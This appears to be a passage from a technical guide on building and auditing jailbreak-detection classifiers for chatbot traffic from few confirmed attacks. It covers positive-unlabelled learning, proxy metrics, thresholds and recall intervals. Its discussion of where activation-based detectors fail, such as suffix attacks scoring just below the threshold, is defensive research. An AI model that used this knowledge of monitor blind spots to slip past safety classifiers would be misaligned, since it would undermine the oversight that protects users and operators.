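Experts can also read less if they review only some of the cases a model has labelled. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) is a second-hand account of a Google system in which a language model labels the pool first, and experts judge only the confusing cases where its two classes overlap. The 10,000x figure is an upper limit and does not indicate the starting size a smaller team would need.

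Active learning, like any review of flagged prompts, misses attacks that the current model scores as clearly safe, unless they happen to be in the randomly selected group.

### Fifty confirmed attacks and a million prompts

No published study appears to compare positive-unlabelled learning with synthetic data, variants, model labels and active learning on the same jailbreaks, so the comparison below is based on separate experiments and on what each method requires.

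| Approach | What the team needs besides the 50 attacks | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Permission to train on the logs, and an estimate of π if it wants probabilities | Attacks unlike the 50 |
| Synthetic data from a policy | A clear policy and a model willing to write harmful text | Attack styles the writing model does not produce |
| Variants of known attacks | One good example of each technique | Techniques nobody has noticed |
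| A language model as annotator | Permission to run it on the logs, and some human labels to check it | Attacks the judge misreads, unless people find them |
| Active learning | Reviewers and a usable first classifier | Attacks that score low |

Markov and colleagues' results give some idea of when unlabelled data is worth using. They added 100,000 unlabelled inputs from live traffic, with a penalty that pushed the model to represent public examples and live traffic similarly. This is not positive-unlabelled learning, but it serves a similar purpose. When the only labels came from public data, the self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had 60,000 labelled inputs from its own traffic, that score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the scores for some other categories fell.

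In 40 hours, at a minute per prompt, reviewers can read 2,400 prompts. A random selection of that size would contain two or three attacks, and one enriched 20-fold, as in OpenAI's rarer categories, would contain about 48. Those 48 would nearly double the confirmed set, and unlike variants, they would be attacks that people had actually sent to the service.

The methods work better together than the table suggests. A sensible start is to write variants of the 50 attacks, along with harmless prompts in the same style, and train a first detector on these and the pool. Suppose that at a loose threshold the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 1% of the benign prompts, or 10,940 prompts in total. A language-model judge then needs to label only these, about 1% of the logs. If it passes on 90% of the flagged attacks and 2% of the flagged benign prompts, reviewers receive 1,055 prompts, 81%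 of them attacks, and can read them in about 18 hours. The 2% is optimistic because the flagged benign prompts are the ones that most resemble attacks. At 20%, reviewers receive 2,853 prompts and need 48 hours, which is still manageable. Reviewers should also read some unflagged prompts, since every stage can miss the same attack.

Positive-unlabelled training still has to correct for the attacks left in the pool. Synthetic examples are a poor fit for this method because they are not a random sample of live attacks. If a model wrote every malicious example and people wrote every prompt in the pool, the classifier may learn to recognise machine-written text. The harmless counterparts reduce that risk.

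Synthetic attacks do not fix the risk estimate. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the synthetic attacks but only half of the real ones, and flags 0.1% of benign prompts. It flags 0.15% of the pool. A correction computed from the synthetic attacks subtracts 0.099 percentage points for hidden attacks when it should subtract 0.05, so the false positive rate appears to be about 0.05%, half its true value. It is safer to use the synthetic attacks as extra malicious training data and compute the subtracted term from the 50 real attacks alone, although 50 examples make that term noisy.

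If privacy rules let software process the logs but forbid people to read them, a team can still train on the logs and perhaps run an automated judge on them, but nobody can check the judge's labels. If the rules forbid any use of the logs, the team has to rely on variants, synthetic data and benign prompts from paid contractors, as Sharma and colleagues did.

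## How can such a classifier be tested without labelled benign data?

Developers need to know how many attacks a detector catches and how many harmless prompts it blocks. Most test measures normally need labelled examples of both classes. Developers can calculate a few of them from confirmed attacks and an unlabelled pool, and others if they also know the prevalence π. The rest require people to read prompts.

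### Recall, and a stand-in for the F score

Recall is the easiest metric to measure, because the developer can count how many held-out confirmed attacks the detector flags. Under the *selected completely at random* (SCAR) assumption, this estimate also applies to the attacks hidden in the unlabelled data. If a jailbreak template appears in both the training and test sets, the detector may have memorised it, so holding out whole families of attack is safer than holding out individual prompts.

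Mislabelled prompts in the test set distort the figure, and Jain and colleagues derived a correction. Let m be the share of the confirmed set that the detector flags, q the share of the pool that it flags, and b the share of the confirmed set that really is malicious. Then

recall = [(1 − π)·m − (1 − b)·q] / (b − π).

When attacks are rare, this is almost the same as dividing m by b. If ten of 100 confirmed attacks are really benign and the detector flags 81 of the 100, the corrected recall is 90%. The formula assumes that the ten mislabelled prompts are a random sample of benign prompts. But mislabelled prompts usually look like attacks. If the detector flags all ten along with 81 real attacks, the formula gives a recall of 101%.

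Precision is out of reach without π. Bekker and Davis show why recall squared divided by the share flagged, the criterion that Lee and Liu used to tune their classifier, can partly replace it. Precision equals πr/q, where r is recall, so

precision × recall = π · r²/q.

Since π is the same for every detector, ranking detectors by r²/q ranks them by precision times recall. The F score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually but not always gives the same order. Suppose a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds for one detector.

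| Threshold | Prompts flagged | Attacks among them | Recall | r²/q | F score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,899 | 900 | 90% | 427 | 0.62 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 650 | 65% | 423 | 0.65 |

The stand-in is slightly higher at the loose threshold, while the F score is slightly higher at the strict one. A developer who knows π can skip the stand-in and compute the F score directly as 2πr/(q + π).

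### Hidden attacks that look like false alarms

Counting the whole pool as benign overstates the false positive rate f, as it did for the naive classifier, because

share of the pool flagged = (1 − π)·f + π·r.

At the loose threshold, the false positive rate measured on the pool is 0.19%, while the true rate is 0.1%. If the detector had a true false positive rate of 5%, the same 900 attacks would raise the measured rate only to 5.085%. The distortion matters only when the false positive rate is about as low as the prevalence of attacks, which is where safety classifiers often have to operate.

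A developer who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% might therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags 0.1% of the pool, which is the strict threshold in the table. The true false positive rate is then 0.035%, and the detector misses 250 attacks that it would have caught at 0.1%. If the developer set the threshold to flag only 0.05% of this traffic, the detector could catch at most half of the attacks, even if it ranked every prompt perfectly.

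Treating the pool as benign can also make a worse detector look better. Suppose a rival has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.12%, both worse than the detector's at its loose threshold. The rival flags 0.17% of the pool and the detector flags 0.19%, so the rival appears to raise fewer false alarms. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) warned of this kind of mistake in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* and worked out bounds on the true rates.

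1. Rank all the inputs by score. Under SCAR, the hidden attacks should be spread along the ranking in the same way as the known ones.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for recall at each position from the known attacks.
3. Multiply both ends of the interval by the number of hidden attacks. This gives the highest and lowest number of attacks among the flagged inputs.
4. Count the other flagged inputs as false alarms.

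With 45 of 50 held-out attacks flagged, the 95% interval for recall is 78% to 97%. That puts the number of attacks among the 1,899 flagged prompts between 782 and 967, the false positive rate between 0.093% and 0.112%, and precision between 41% and 51%. These ranges assume that π is exact. If the developer believes that the traffic contains 2,000 attacks when it contains 1,000, the same calculation at 90% recall gives a false positive rate of about 0.01%. An estimate of 2,500 would imply 2,250 attacks among the 1,899 flagged prompts, which is impossible. Claesen and colleagues point out that such a result means that the assumed recall, the assumed share of hidden attacks, or both are too high.

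### Proxy AUROC and proxy accuracy

Two measures let a developer compare detectors without any labelled benign prompts. Proxy AUROC is the measured AUROC from the earlier discussion of label noise, with the pool counted as benign. For separately drawn samples,

proxy AUROC = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC.

AUROC computed on confirmed attacks against the unlabelled pool ranks detectors correctly without π, and Wang and colleagues proved in their benchmark paper that this also holds when the confirmed attacks are drawn from that pool. Both results assume SCAR and enough data. With 50 held-out attacks, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.01 between detectors may be due to chance.

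Proxy accuracy is

2π · recall + (share of the pool not flagged),

and subtracting π from it gives the true accuracy. It requires a value for π, and confirmed attacks that came from the pool have to go back in before the count. Like the corrected risk, it favours a detector that flags nothing when attacks are rare. Such a detector scores 1, against 0.9999 for the detector at its loose threshold.

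Neither measure focuses on the low false positive rates at which a safety classifier works. Partial AUROC does, because it averages recall over a limited range of rates, such as 0 to 10%. It is more affected by hidden attacks, since they cluster at the top of the pool's ranking. Kumagai and colleagues correct for them using π. To find the score at which the false positive rate falls to a given limit, they go through the scores in ascending order and stop at the first one whose corrected rate is within the limit. If the estimate falls below zero, they set it to zero.

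Their training experiments on images of clothing show how much the hidden positives matter. They trained classifiers to maximise partial AUROC, either treating the pool as negative or correcting for the positives in it. With 10% positives in the pool, the uncorrected classifier scored 0.926 and the corrected one 0.943 over false positive rates up to 20%. Over rates up to 10%, they scored 0.824 and 0.924. With 20% positives, the scores were 0.649 and 0.914. Safety classifiers work at far lower false positive rates, but attacks are also far rarer in chat traffic than positives were in these pools.

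### What happens when the labelled negatives are taken away

Proxy measures also matter for choosing each method's settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop training. Many published papers tuned these settings on labelled negatives, so their results are higher than a developer without verified benign data should expect.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference for 17 methods on two photograph datasets and two datasets of printed or handwritten characters. They trained each method with several randomly chosen settings, then selected the best version separately by accuracy on correct labels, proxy accuracy and proxy AUROC. The table gives test accuracy for one task on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with equal numbers of positive and negative test images.

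| Method | Chosen with correct labels | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.1% |
| Unbiased estimator, corrected for the sampling | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Non-negative estimator | 82.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Non-negative estimator, corrected for the sampling | 86.4% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Score-trend method from *Beyond Myopia* | 81.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

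The score-trend method found nearly all the hidden frauds in its own paper's credit-card test, but on this image task it did no better than chance when its version was chosen by proxy accuracy, without labelled negatives. The chosen version labelled almost every image positive. The other methods lost between 0.3 and 2.6 percentage points on this task from using proxy accuracy, which a developer could accept.

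Proxy AUROC is a poor guide to the threshold. For one method, the version selected by proxy AUROC had an AUROC of 0.926, higher than the version chosen with correct labels, but its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its scores ranked the images well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A developer who selects a detector by proxy AUROC therefore has to set the threshold separately.

The corrected rows in the table adjust for the removal of labelled positives from the unlabelled pool. Both estimators assume that nothing has been removed, but most papers test them on a pool that is missing those positives. If half of all inputs are positive and reviewers label 30% of the positives, the positive share of the remaining pool drops from 50% to 41%, but the method subtracts losses as if it were still 50%.

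Because of the mismatch, accuracy without the correction fell as more positives got labels, even though the method then had more information. The correction described earlier, putting the labelled positives back into the pool, raised the accuracy of one method from 56% to 77% on a task with larger photographs. Wang and colleagues say that it consistently helps, but their tables include exceptions. Dist-PU, for example, gained more than five points on one CIFAR-10 task and lost about a point on the other. Comparisons published before this benchmark may therefore have made methods that assume two samples look worse than they are.

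When models were selected by proxy accuracy, a different method won each of the four photograph tasks. The corrected Dist-PU came first on one task with 87.1% but scored 60.4% on another, where the best method reached 76.6%. The corrected unbiased estimator, whose basic form dates from 2015, was within 1.2 points of the best on the first of these tasks. None of the data sets contained text, and positives were common in all of them, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method to use on chat traffic, and a developer has to test a few on the data at hand.

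### Real users and strict thresholds

Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that read a model's internal activations. They used labelled benign prompts, and their results show how much depends on where those prompts come from. They set thresholds for an intended false positive rate of 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the actual rate on prompts that real people had sent to chatbots.

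MTK, the detector that follows a prompt's path through the model's layers, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these real prompts, depending on the model it was protecting. On WildChat, the log of real conversations, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. Most of the rates were higher than chance would explain, even with only 200 prompts. Removing the WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases barely changed the rates, so hidden attacks weren't the main cause.

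Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5% but greatly reduced recall. For MTK on Llama 2, average recall over twelve families of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The next table gives average recall over the same families at a stricter rate of 1%, again with the threshold set on real users' prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those of known unsafe prompts. The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the activations from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

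| Detector and protected model | AUROC | Recall at a 5% rate | Recall at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| GradSafe, Llama 2 | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 0.930 | 52.9% | 26.8% |

The 41.6% recall was the highest of any activation-based detector at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector with the best AUROC caught 17.4% of attacks at that rate. In a million prompts containing 1,000 attacks, it would catch 174 and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

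Averages over attack families hide worse failures on individual ones. Against one family, which adds a string of characters to the end of each request, MTK on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 but a recall of 11.4% at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%. Lowering the threshold until that rate reached 7.6% would have caught every attack, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. A perplexity filter had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, but it caught all of these attacks on three of the four models even at the 1% false positive rate.

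The choice of reference examples mattered as much as the threshold. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 benign and malicious prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues resampled only that bank, recall on the same family ranged from 0% to 100% on one model, although average AUROC hardly changed. The random seeds set in MTK's released software ranked first or second of 50 by average AUROC on all four models. Replacing 200 malicious examples in the bank with examples of the troublesome family raised recall on it from 0.2% to 100% on Llama 3, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut average recall on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve recall on the target family.

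These tests used published attacks, and none of the attackers was trying to evade the detector. The benign samples were also small for measuring such low false-positive rates. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest-scoring ones, and the actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The study doesn't show how these detectors would perform at 0.1%.

Anthropic's experience suggests that prompts from real users are a reasonable basis for a strict threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public log. Three systems built from these classifiers flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's live traffic. WildChat therefore overestimated the live rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, which meant fewer refusals than expected. Attacks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are probably so rare in WildChat that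 they hardly distort a threshold of 0.1%. This would not hold for a detector of all jailbreaks, which are less rare there.

### A workable audit

The formulas above become much less important if people can read some of the flagged prompts. An audit could go like this.

1. Draw a random sample of recent traffic that played no part in training or in setting the threshold, and have the detector score all of it. A sample of 200,000 prompts would contain about 200 attacks, and the detector at its loose threshold would flag about 380 prompts.
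2. Have people read every flagged prompt, or a random selection if there are too many. At a minute each, 380 prompts take a little over six hours.
3. Calculate precision and the false positive rate. If 180 of the flagged prompts are attacks, precision is 47%, give or take five points. The other 200 are false alarms, so the false positive rate is 0.1%, give or take about 0.014 points.
4. Test recall on held-out attacks from sources that contributed nothing to the training set, and report it separately for each family.
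5. Have people read some random unflagged prompts as well.

The results of step 3 depend on the reviewers' accuracy, but not on SCAR or an estimate of π. Scoring the sample first reduces how much people have to read. If they read 3,000 random prompts without looking at the scores, they would come across only about three of the detector's false alarms.

Recall is still the least reliable measurement, and the best available check is to test on attacks from a new source. Cunningham and colleagues measured recall on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, and their best probe of the model's activations missed about 1.4% of the attacks. A developer without a red team can leave one family of attacks out of training, test on it, then repeat this for every family. If recall is 95% on familiar families and 40% on omitted ones, 40% is the better guess for recall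 on new jailbreaks.

The number of held-out attacks limits what can be concluded from any of these figures. The table gives the 95% confidence interval when a detector catches 90% of the held-out attacks.

| Held-out attacks | Caught | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

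About 50 attacks is the smallest number that gives a usable interval, and even then the detector may be missing anywhere from 3% to 22% of attacks. A developer who needs to show that recall is at least 95% needs 59 attacks without a single miss. Distinguishing 95% recall from 90% takes more than 400 attacks per detector, or fewer if both detectors are tested on the same attacks and mostly miss the same ones. One of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests had only 19 prompts, so a measured recall of 74% could mean a true recall anywhere from 49% to 91%.

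These figures count independent attacks. Piet and colleagues had 3,000 jailbreaks built from 76 templates, so their number of independent attacks is closer to 76 than to 3,000.

A team with only 50 confirmed attacks needs them for training as well as testing. It can divide them into five groups, keeping each family together, and train five detectors, each on a different four of the groups. Each detector is then tested on the group left out of its training, so every attack is used for testing once, on a detector trained without any attacks from its family. The combined recall is probably a little lower than that of the final detector, which is trained on all 50 attacks instead of about 40.
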